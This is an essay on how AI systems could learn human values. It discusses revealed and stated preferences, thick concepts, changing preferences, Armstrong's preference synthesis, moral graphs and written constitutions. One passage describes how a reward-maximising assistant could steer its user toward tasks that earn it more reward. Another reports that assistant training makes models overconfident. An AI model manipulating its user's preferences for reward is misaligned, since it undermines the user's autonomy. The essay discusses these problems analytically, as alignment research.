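A dinner host offers Ana a small slice of cake or a medium one, and she takes the small one. If there had been a large slice as well, she would have taken the medium. By the usual standards this is inconsistent, because adding a slice she doesn't take would reverse her choice between the other two. But her choices make sense, because she likes cake but thinks it is rude to take the largest slice. The economist Amartya Sen used cases like this to attack the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he calls that idea "essentially confused", because nobody can judge consistency without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

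In another of his cases, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out a difference between such cases. The guest doesn't want to have tea with a drug user. That wish can be stated without mentioning the menu, which only provides evidence about the host, so an analyst can explain the guest's change of choice as a change in beliefs. A rule against taking the largest slice has to refer to the other slices, so what Ana cares about depends on the menu itself.

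Economists have a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) add a norm to the standard theory, which lists the options that are off limits on each menu. A ranking explains Ana's choices if she always takes the highest-ranked option the norm allows. When there are two slices, politeness rules out the medium one, so she takes the small one. When there are three, it rules out the large one, so she takes the medium one, the larger of the two left. Both choices fit a preference for more cake. Bossert and Suzumura give the exact conditions under which a record of choices fits a ranking in this way, and without a norm these reduce to the standard conditions.

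The analyst has to know the norm beforehand, though. Suppose a third slice appears only when the host's child is at the table, and the smallest slice is always for the child. With two slices, Ana can take either and chooses the small one. With three, she can't take the small one, so she chooses the medium one over the large one. The same two choices now fit the opposite preference, for less cake. An assistant cutting a slice for Ana at home should make it big if she was being polite and small if she was leaving the smallest for the child. An analyst could also treat every option she turned down as forbidden, and then any record of choices would count as consistent.

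Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a more general version, in which the analyst says when taking a slice from one menu is the same act as taking it from another. If it is always the same act, the ordinary theory applies and Ana is inconsistent. If it never is, the theory can fit anything, as a utility function over complete histories can. A useful answer lies between these two, and the analyst has to bring it in from outside. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore conclude that redescribing the options does not refute Sen's point. They also think Bossert and Suzumura are too strict in treating norms as absolute limits. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't had one for five years may well take the last one in the bowl.

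A defender of revealed preference can reply that two choices are too few to reveal Ana's reason. The analyst could watch her choose among three slices when she is alone. If she takes the largest, that supports the politeness reading, and the analyst doesn't have to take her word for it. Economists have some reason to prefer this kind of evidence. Ana could claim to have been polite when she was really on a diet, and she could say so without giving anything up, whereas she gave up some cake when she left the large slice. So other choices could reveal her reason even though the two dinners don't. The private test still depends on the assumption that nothing else changes when the other guests leave, and an analyst who had never heard of table manners would have little reason to try it.

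Sen had made a related point earlier about why people help others. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe the three motives he distinguished in *Rational Fools* (1977). Narrow self-interest is pursuing one's own welfare, where that depends only on the goods one enjoys oneself. With sympathy, other people's fortunes also affect one's welfare. With commitment, one acts for reasons other than one's own welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of hearing that others are being tortured, which involves sympathy if the knowledge makes you sick, and commitment if you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

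Suppose Ana gives 20 coins a month to a campaign against torture, either to relieve her own distress or out of commitment to ending torture. Her bank records would be the same either way, but the two motives call for different kinds of help. If she only wants relief, an assistant could provide it more cheaply by keeping the news from her. If she acts from commitment, hiding the news would defeat her purpose. Economists can treat commitment as another preference by defining utility to cover whatever moves people to choose, including duty. This works for predicting her donations, but a higher utility then no longer means that Ana is better off, so someone who wants to know how well her life is going needs other evidence. A different choice could still reveal her motive. If someone offered Ana a pill that made her forget about the torture, she would have reason to take it only if relief was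 all she wanted.

### Concepts that describe and evaluate

When we call a firefighter courageous, we mean that she faced danger and did well to face it. Philosophers call concepts like courage thick, because they describe and evaluate at once. "Better" is thin, because it evaluates without describing anything. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preference is a thin concept too. A preference ranks one option over another, and a utility function built from preferences doesn't include what made the preferred option better. They think people work out their preferences from values such as beauty, humour and health, and that a system needs those values to predict what someone would want in an unfamiliar situation.

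Suppose Ana often picks films in which someone runs into a burning building to save a child. A program that has only her choices and some physical facts about each film might infer that she likes to see people in danger, and recommend a film about a man who runs into a burning building to win a bet. Ana would think that film was stupid. To tell courage from recklessness, the program has to judge whether the goal was worth the risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what is already known in its field, and that judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do.

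This is part of a broader critique of what they call the preferentist approach to alignment. The table lists the four theses they attribute to that approach, along with their main objections.

| Thesis | Main objections |
|---|---|
| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent | People depart from this systematically, can't always rank their options, and construct their preferences from reasons and values |
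| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should meet this standard | Rationality doesn't require complete preferences, exact maximisation is often too hard to compute, and the theory is silent on which preferences are worth having |
| Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | Preferences change, vary with context and depend on other people, and some are unacceptable |
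| Aligning a system with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | Adding up preferences hides disagreements about values and may not track what is good for people or acceptable to them |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these theses as a cluster of related views and say that most alignment methods assume at least two of them. But accepting one thesis doesn't require accepting the others. A developer can train a reward model on comparisons because it works well enough, without believing that rational agents must maximise expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They think reward learning is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another.

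They worry about applying the results beyond such tasks. A labeller who compares two answers usually judges how good each one is as an answer, for example how well it follows the instructions, rather than what would be good for the user overall. If Ana asks for a cake recipe every night, the answer that follows her instructions best is a recipe, whatever the effect on her health. A reward model fitted to such comparisons is a reasonable guide to answering single requests but a poor one to looking after someone for years.

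The best reply to the argument from thick concepts is that a utility function can take courage as an input. The mathematics doesn't restrict inputs to physical facts, and a large network could learn the complicated rule that separates the rescuer from the man with the bet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this reply, but they object that using a single function still means assuming that different values always trade off against each other, and that the function doesn't record why a person struck a particular balance. Incommensurable values are a real difficulty, but the lack of reasons matters less if the function gives the right answer in every new case.

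It is less clear that a program could learn the concept from choices in the first place. Ana's films might include twenty rescues and no bets, and many rules would fit those twenty. If the analyst knew what she would pick from every possible pair of films, the right rule would have to place the bet where she does, so choices could in principle reveal the concept, but no real log comes close to that. Reward models for chatbots often handle such cases anyway, because they usually start as language models, which have learned roughly what words like "courage" mean from human writing. Their success is therefore poor evidence that comparisons contain the concept.

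Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single utility function with a model of decisions in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options separately under each value. Then they weigh the values against each other as far as they can, depending on the situation, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they decide what to do. Ana might judge her two job offers for music and for closeness to her parents, give her parents more weight in a year when her father is ill, and choose accordingly. If he recovers, a program that kept the two judgements separate could update the weights without starting again.

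An analyst who sees only Ana's decisions would have even more to guess under this model than before. If she takes the teaching job, she may think highly of it as a musical career or care a great deal about her parents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may provide too little information. They also suggest treating many human errors as sensible uses of limited time and memory, so that choices made after longer thought count as better evidence of what someone wants. This could rule out some of the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be compatible with the same behaviour, but it relies on a normative assumption that longer thought brings people's choices closer to their values. That assumption might fail if Ana thought about the cake for an hour and talked herself into having it, when her first inclination to refuse was right.

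### Values that nobody has acted on

De Font-Reaulx would mind a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had one there, so nothing he has done shows this. Ana's concern for strangers she will never meet raises the same value generalisation problem. Statistics can fill some of these gaps, as when a music service predicts which unfamiliar bands someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners. But this works badly when an outcome matters to someone because of their particular circumstances, and it can't work at all for an unprecedented event, such as a new kind of catastrophe. The problem also grows with a system's power, because a program that could reshape the world would need to know far more about its user's values than one that only picks the next song.

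His solution starts from the fact that people predict each other's values easily. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy. In general, people value many things because they expect them to lead to something else, so a program can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

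$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what the person values about $o$ for its own sake. The impact of $o$ on another outcome $x_i$ is the difference that $o$ makes, by the person's own lights, to the expected value they get from $x_i$.

In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 25% to 5%. If she doesn't value the injection for its own sake, being vaccinated is worth $0.05 \times (-10) - 0.25 \times (-10) = 2$. Then a company brings out a nasal spray, which she believes would cut the risk to 10%. The same formula gives the spray without the vaccine a value of 1.5, although she has never faced a choice about it. If she learned that she was already immune, the value of both would drop to zero. A utility function that only listed "vaccinated: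 2" would predict neither the spray's value nor the drop to zero.

De Font-Reaulx blames the neglect of this structure on how inverse reinforcement learning represents values. He warns that a program might see Miriam get the vaccine and infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. This is partly unfair, since the sequential models already separate the reward for an action from the value of what follows, and a program that included flu among its states could attribute Miriam's choice to avoiding it. But her choice alone couldn't establish that explanation, just as Ana's log couldn't show whether she liked fruit or disliked being sluggish. Miriam may also have got the vaccine to protect her grandmother or because her employer required it. A program would need information about what she believes the vaccine does, and why that matters to her, before it could predict what she would think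 of the spray.

He is surely right that instrumental reasoning greatly reduces what a system has to learn from behaviour, but the system still needs a source for $r(o)$. The scorpion is an easy case because almost everyone wants to stay healthy. His own list of things people value also includes fast cars, freedom of speech and the survival of the tiger. If Ana cares about tigers for their own sake and has never had a chance to help one, a system can't infer this from her groceries or her health. She would reveal it if she were asked or had the chance to act on it, so it is missing only from the choices she has actually made.

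De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when Ana ate fruit to clear toxins from her blood. His example is someone who wants to smoke only because they think it barely affects their health. The formula gives smoking a high value if it uses this person's probabilities and a negative value if it uses accurate ones, but it doesn't determine which value a helpful system should act on.

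### Which of a person's preferences count

Suppose that for five years Ana chooses concerts over quiet evenings at home 73% of the time. Then she moves to a town with few concerts, and over the next five years she gradually loses interest, until she chooses quiet evenings 73% of the time even when a concert is on. With $\beta = 1$, the fitted utility difference is 1 in favour of concerts at first and 1 in favour of quiet evenings by the end. An analyst who pooled equal amounts of data from those two points would get a difference of 0, which fits her at neither. Letting the utility function change over time fixes the fit, but it doesn't help an assistant decide, on the day she moves, whether to take a ten-year lease near the one concert hall.

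Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways preferences change, including learning. If Ana had discovered that concerts gave her headaches, an assistant could aim at what she would want if she were fully informed, and her later choices would be the better guide. It could likewise aim at what she would want after thinking harder. But Ana may have learned nothing in her new town. She may have adapted to what was available, as Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have observed people doing in poor or oppressive conditions, or she may have deliberately taught herself to enjoy a quieter life. Her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones, so asking what she would want if fully informed doesn't determine which preferences the assistant should follow.

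Ana's answer will depend on when she is asked. At the start she may say she would hate to become someone who never goes out. Ten years later she may say she used to be restless and is glad it passed. Both answers are sincere, but each reflects one of the two sets of preferences in dispute. Adding up her satisfaction across the years would require a weight for each year, and she would probably choose different weights at different times. Even knowing everything she would ever choose or say, in any circumstances, wouldn't settle which of her preferences should count. Changing preferences are therefore a much stronger case against relying on behaviour than the dinner guest or the scorpion, where better-chosen questions would have settled the matter.

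Defenders of revealed preference can reasonably answer that, for most of life, people should decide for themselves at the time. Ana goes to concerts while she likes them and stays in when she doesn't, and nobody has to decide which preference is really hers. When a decision binds her later, as the lease does, we usually still let her make it. This rule is sensible and respects her more than most alternatives would, but it is a rule about whose preferences should have authority, and it doesn't come from her choices. It also assumes that whoever is serving her preferences isn't shaping them.

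An AI assistant could easily shape someone who uses it every day. Suppose it earns an average of 9 points for answering trivia questions and 5 for helping with essays, because trivia is easier to get right. If it maximises its total over many conversations, it has an incentive to steer its user towards trivia. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that making the reward depend on the task doesn't remove this incentive, since the system can still compare one task with another. They propose giving it no preference between different sequences of tasks, so that it tries to do well at whatever the user asks. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

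Optimising for Ana's current preferences isn't safe either, because doing so can still change them in ways she wouldn't want. An assistant would need some account of which influences are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that it isn't obvious how to decide this. A friend who takes Ana to her first opera changes her tastes, and so does an app that gets her hooked on short videos. In both cases she may choose more of the same afterwards and say she is happy with it.

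Other people's preferences and norms also shape a person's own. Someone may follow a custom only to avoid a fuss, but a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent values. A utility function can include other people's utilities, but a system that serves several people then needs a rule for counting them. If Ana gives half as much weight to Ben's welfare as to her own, and the system adds her utility to his, Ben's welfare counts one and a half times. The sum doesn't show whether Ana wants this or would think it unfair to people who have no friends.

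Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to match its user's preferences. The people affected would have to negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant might tell Ana that people who move to quiet towns often stop going to concerts, and then sign the lease if she still wants it. That seems better than averaging the preferences of her past and future selves. People will disagree about details such as how hard the assistant should try to talk her out of a decision she may regret, because some would rather be warned and others prefer to be left alone.

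## Learning values from words, reasons and written principles

Ana could also tell an assistant what she wants. She can explain things her log leaves out, such as her concern for tigers or why she took the small slice of cake. But what she says can also be vague, incomplete or insincere, and the assistant still has to decide what to do when she says one thing and does another.

### Instructions compared with past choices

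Economists call the preferences people put into words stated preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI system learns more from stated preferences or from choices. They asked adults in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for well-known departures from expected utility. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and they could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Their bonus depended on one lottery that either they or an agent had picked, which gave them a reason to write good instructions. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into them, which left 267.

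For each participant, one agent received the 13 earlier choices and another received the written instructions. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The agent given the choices correctly predicted 74% of the later choices, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71%. This difference is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 choices per person. An agent given no information about the person scored 65%, so neither kind of information added much. A standard economic model of risk aversion with Boltzmann errors scored 75% using the same 13 choices, a result not significantly different from the language model's.

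Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for departures from expected utility. Two choices from the easy pairs raised the score only from 65% to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions based on each participant's 13 choices, an agent that followed them scored 73%, about the same as the agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants', and words like "expected" and "value" appeared in them much more often. This shows that language can carry the information in the choices, but not that it adds anything to them, because Claude was summarising choices it had been given. The result also depends on the writer, since instructions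 by GPT-5.4 led to a score of 71%, no better than the participants' own.

Results varied widely around this average. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Instructions did especially badly for people who violated the independence axiom. Someone violates it if they prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller, because the second pair only divides both chances by four. The first set of lotteries could reveal up to four violations. Each one was associated with a score 4.1 points lower for instructions and 2.6 points lower for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts to describe, and that their choices combine those parts without the person having to explain them.

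Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

The experiment measured success by later choices, so it can't test whether choices leave out part of what people value. Suppose Ana writes, "I take the safe lottery out of fear, and I wish I didn't." An agent that acted on her wish would lose a point every time she took the safe lottery again, while an agent that copied her fearful choices would gain one. What she writes can therefore improve an agent's score only by helping it match her later choices. Lotteries over modest sums also involve little that people care about beyond money and risk. Ellis and Huang note that when statements and choices diverge, for example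 because someone gives too much weight to the present, it may be unclear which shows the person's true preferences.

### What people ask for

What people say they want from chatbots can differ from what they choose when using them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to a survey question about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

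The researchers also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with language models. Twelve answers contained factual claims, and nine of those answers had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they illustrate a problem with learning from comparisons, because a reward model trained on those picks would learn to favour the errors. If the same user has asked for accurate answers, that request is evidence that the pick was a mistake.

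To use that evidence, a developer needs a way to check facts that doesn't depend on the user. A user could sincerely ask for the truth and still reject it, as one participant may have done when they asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda.

People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted sources and expert consensus, some wanted to hear every side, and some wanted unpopular views without "political correctness". People disagreed more openly about whether an AI system should seem human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% were in favour and 33% were against. Many also attached conditions that a choice between two answers can't express, such as that the system should never sound human unless someone asks it to.

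The percentages are rough. The answers averaged 40 words and reflect whatever came to mind first, so people may have left out things they take for granted. For instance, nobody asked for a forgiving assistant, but that is weak evidence that nobody wants one. Two people independently coded a sample of the answers for the values they contained and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

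### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong proposes looking for preferences in people's mental models because he thinks choices and statements can both fail to reflect what someone wants. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says that when people knowingly lie about what they want, their words differ from what they are picturing as the better option.

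His method starts with partial preferences. To form one, a person pictures a small part of the world and changes one thing in it. Ana might imagine going to the cinema with and without Ben and find that she would rather he came. Almost everything else could be different without affecting her preference. Each partial preference has a weight that represents how strongly she feels. Ana has only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the method also counts those she would make if asked a short hypothetical question. The questions have to be short because a long one could change her opinion.

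A program then groups similar answers, ignores small differences due to phrasing, and extends her preferences to situations she hasn't considered. It combines these preferences into one utility function, using her preferences about her own preferences to adjust the weights.

Suppose the pleasure of cake has a weight of 3 for Ana and avoiding a sluggish day has a weight of 2, so cake is ahead by 1. She also wishes, with a weight of 2, that cravings had less influence on what she eats. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which works through an example of the method, lets preferences like this change the weights of the preferences they are about. If the wish takes 2 off the weight of her craving, fruit is ahead by 1. The method can therefore settle her friends' argument about whether eating the cake is a weakness, which her log could not do. But this depends on assuming both that a wish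 about a craving should reduce the craving's weight and how large the reduction should be; if the wish had a weight of 0.5, cake would still be ahead.

The method also needs rules for combining preferences when the person has no view on how to combine them. Armstrong's default is to add up preferences about the world, but to treat preferences about oneself more cautiously, so that none goes too far unmet. Suppose Ana wants to be a good musician and a good daughter. One way of life scores 9 for music and 1 for family, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first life by 10 to 9, while a rule that gives most weight to the lower score favours the second. Ana can override this default if she has a strong enough view about how to combine her preferences.

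Default rules can also add preferences that the agent doesn't have. In the toy model, a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes dislikes seeing an egg move along a conveyor belt, but has no view on whether an egg is better on the belt or on the floor. The method fills this gap by giving belt positions and floor positions the same average value. An egg at the start of the belt then scores higher than an egg on the floor, although nothing in the robot's preferences supports this. Similarly, if Ana had compared cakes only with cakes and fruits only with fruits, the method would rank her favourite cake above an average fruit. In the robot's case, a further preference that only the sorting bins should matter happens to remove the unsupported values.

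Armstrong thinks gaps like these are a harder problem than contradictions. He gives the example of an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. People have views about resisting tyranny and about putting up with governments they voted against, but this case has features of both, and many people have no preference about it until they face it. He therefore recommends avoiding futures so strange that our moral categories stop working. One critic gives a harder example. Someone may value conscious experiences that feel good, but to extend this value to every possible world, a program would have to know which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning is not adequate for this.

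A reader of the toy model also criticises its weights, because people find it hard to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and often don't realise it. A program that relied on their answers would build the errors into the utility function, so the reader would like it to learn about such errors from other kinds of data.

There is also no independent way to check the result. Armstrong's procedure constructs a utility function, and he doesn't claim that there is a true one in Ana's head to compare it with. She could object to the result, but people tend to object to a machine's account of what they really want, even when it is right. The function also describes her at one moment. Armstrong wants something stable because he worries that preferences will otherwise drift in ways nobody controls. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't determine whether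 the function should describe the Ana who loves concerts or the one who later prefers to stay in.

### Asking for the reasons behind a view

Another approach is to ask people for the considerations behind their views and keep them in the data. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. Suppose Ana is looking for a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend. It has to be open, but that is only a practical requirement. She also wants it to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which reflects something she values.

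Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the answer should take into account. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarised their answers as a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

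The researchers then studied how the values relate to each other. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one. After they merged duplicates, this "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

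Klingefjord and colleagues picked the leading values using PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along chains of links. If people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, then C also benefits from B's win over A. In the abortion case, one value, "Informed Autonomy", came from someone with relevant experience, meaning a woman who had considered having an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank ordering but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. The example is encouraging, but it covers only one value.

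The process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't ranked highest. Participants whose first message was more ideological were just as likely to feel that the values they submitted expressed what they cared about. Participants were also as likely to approve of a card written for a different question (38.3%) as one written for their own (38.2%), which suggests that the cards apply beyond the case that prompted them. That test was fairly easy to pass, though, because the program favoured popular or recent cards and showed people the ones most similar to their own.

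The moral graph records what people were paying attention to, which a comparison of two answers can't. But it relies heavily on GPT-4, as Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. The model wrote stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to good storytelling. It would help to test how many people would also agree with a story told in the opposite direction. The cards have a similar problem, because a fluent interviewer can suggest a value that sounds attractive and the participant may just accept it.

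The method also assumes that most people's judgement about which value is wiser should count. Suppose Ana's card is about sticking to her resolutions, and most participants think it is wiser to enjoy treats without guilt. The graph would link her value to theirs, even if she thought the change was for the worse. When people disagreed and no balancing value could reconcile them, the researchers left the conflict out of the graph, which they say happened about 4% of the time. In those cases, an assistant would have to use its own discretion.

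### Giving values a structure

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the moral graph as an example of what it calls thick models of value. These models restrict the form a value can take without listing which values people should have, much as grammar restricts the form of sentences but not what people say with them. The restrictions are meant to stop a system from treating an addiction, a passing fashion or a political slogan as a value. The paper describes four kinds of restriction, which a model can combine.

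| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| A value must be part of living well, and not just a means to something else | Acquiring wealth doesn't count if the money is only for buying other things |
| A value or norm must be connected to real situations and practices | A trend isn't a norm just because many people follow it |
| It must serve a useful purpose from many points of view | Honesty tends to be useful to different people at different times, while a local preference may not be |
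| It must improve on an earlier value or norm | Respect for the other person can explain when honesty should come before tact |

These restrictions could help a system handle new situations. If its model of Ana includes the fact that she values honesty as part of respect for her friends, it has some basis for inferring what she would want in a conversation she has never had.

Edelman and colleagues say that their approach doesn't impose a single vision of the good life, and people with very different values could indeed use the same format. But the restrictions still involve judgements that people dispute. If Ana says she enjoys cake, a system has to classify that pleasure as part of living well or as a craving to filter out, and her friends disagree about which it is. Someone who wants to be rich for its own sake might also find that the system doesn't count this as a value. Edelman and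 colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so there is little evidence yet about how often such cases would arise.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down how they want a system to behave. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers using a list of written principles, and the developers train the system on those comparisons. OpenAI's Model Spec also sets out written principles. Their advantage is that anyone can read and dispute them, whereas it is hard to tell what values thousands of separate comparisons add up to.

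Edelman and colleagues object that a system can't work out how to apply a principle from its text alone. Suppose a developer tells a system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers because that helps the student pass, refuse because that helps the student learn, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. If the developer adds "but be safe" after something goes wrong, the system might start refusing all medical questions. Principles collected from the public aren't necessarily clearer; one such exercise produced "The AI should be fun".

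This objection is strongest against short lists of general principles. A longer document can define its terms, set priorities among its principles, and work through difficult cases. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation, and a developer's document could include something similar. But someone would have to choose the cases and decide them. Klingefjord and colleagues note that earlier work on adding case-by-case guidance required the developers to specify beforehand who the experts were.

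How developers train a system may also affect how much weight it gives to what users write. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both a participant's choices and the participant's written instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang link this difference to Anthropic's use of a constitution and OpenAI's use of human feedback. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, if Ana says she wants to eat less cake but keeps ordering it, whether an assistant acts on what she says or what she orders could depend on which company developed the assistant.

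### What language models learn from text

A developer could skip most of this work by telling a language model to be "good" or "wise" and relying on what it has learned from human writing. Klingefjord and colleagues think this could work, but they object that nobody could tell what the model's values were or make sure that they were the best available, rather than average or skewed by the training text.

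A model's knowledge of human values is separate from what it does with that knowledge. Language models learn many common judgements from human writing, such as those about courage, and Ellis and Huang's experiment gives a small numerical example. An agent that got the two easy pairs right and guessed the other eleven would score about 58%, and Claude scored 65% with no information about the person. Claude may have learned how people usually feel about risk, but it could also have done well by picking the lottery with the higher average payout. Either way, Claude can't infer what Ana wants from what most people choose when she differs from them.

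Knowing what people think also doesn't settle whose judgement counts when they disagree. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey, 11% of people mentioned limits on what an AI system will say. Of these, 65% wanted such limits, while 23% opposed them, often because they saw them as censorship. A language model could describe both positions fairly and still have no basis for choosing between them.

Armstrong treats combining different people's values as a separate problem, to be solved after working out what each person wants. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding up everyone's utilities, weighted by intensity, but notes that many preferences are about how other people live, such as wanting them to adopt one's religion. A simple sum would count these along with people's preferences about their own lives. Excluding them would be a different rule, and a model can't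 determine which rule is right by reading more text about what people believe.

Finally, a system may not act on what it has learned. Many people in the survey wanted AI systems to admit when they are unsure. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research which found that language models' confidence closely matches their accuracy before developers train them to be assistants, but that the models are often overconfident afterwards. Training that was meant to make the models more useful therefore made them less reliable at signalling uncertainty, which people had asked for.
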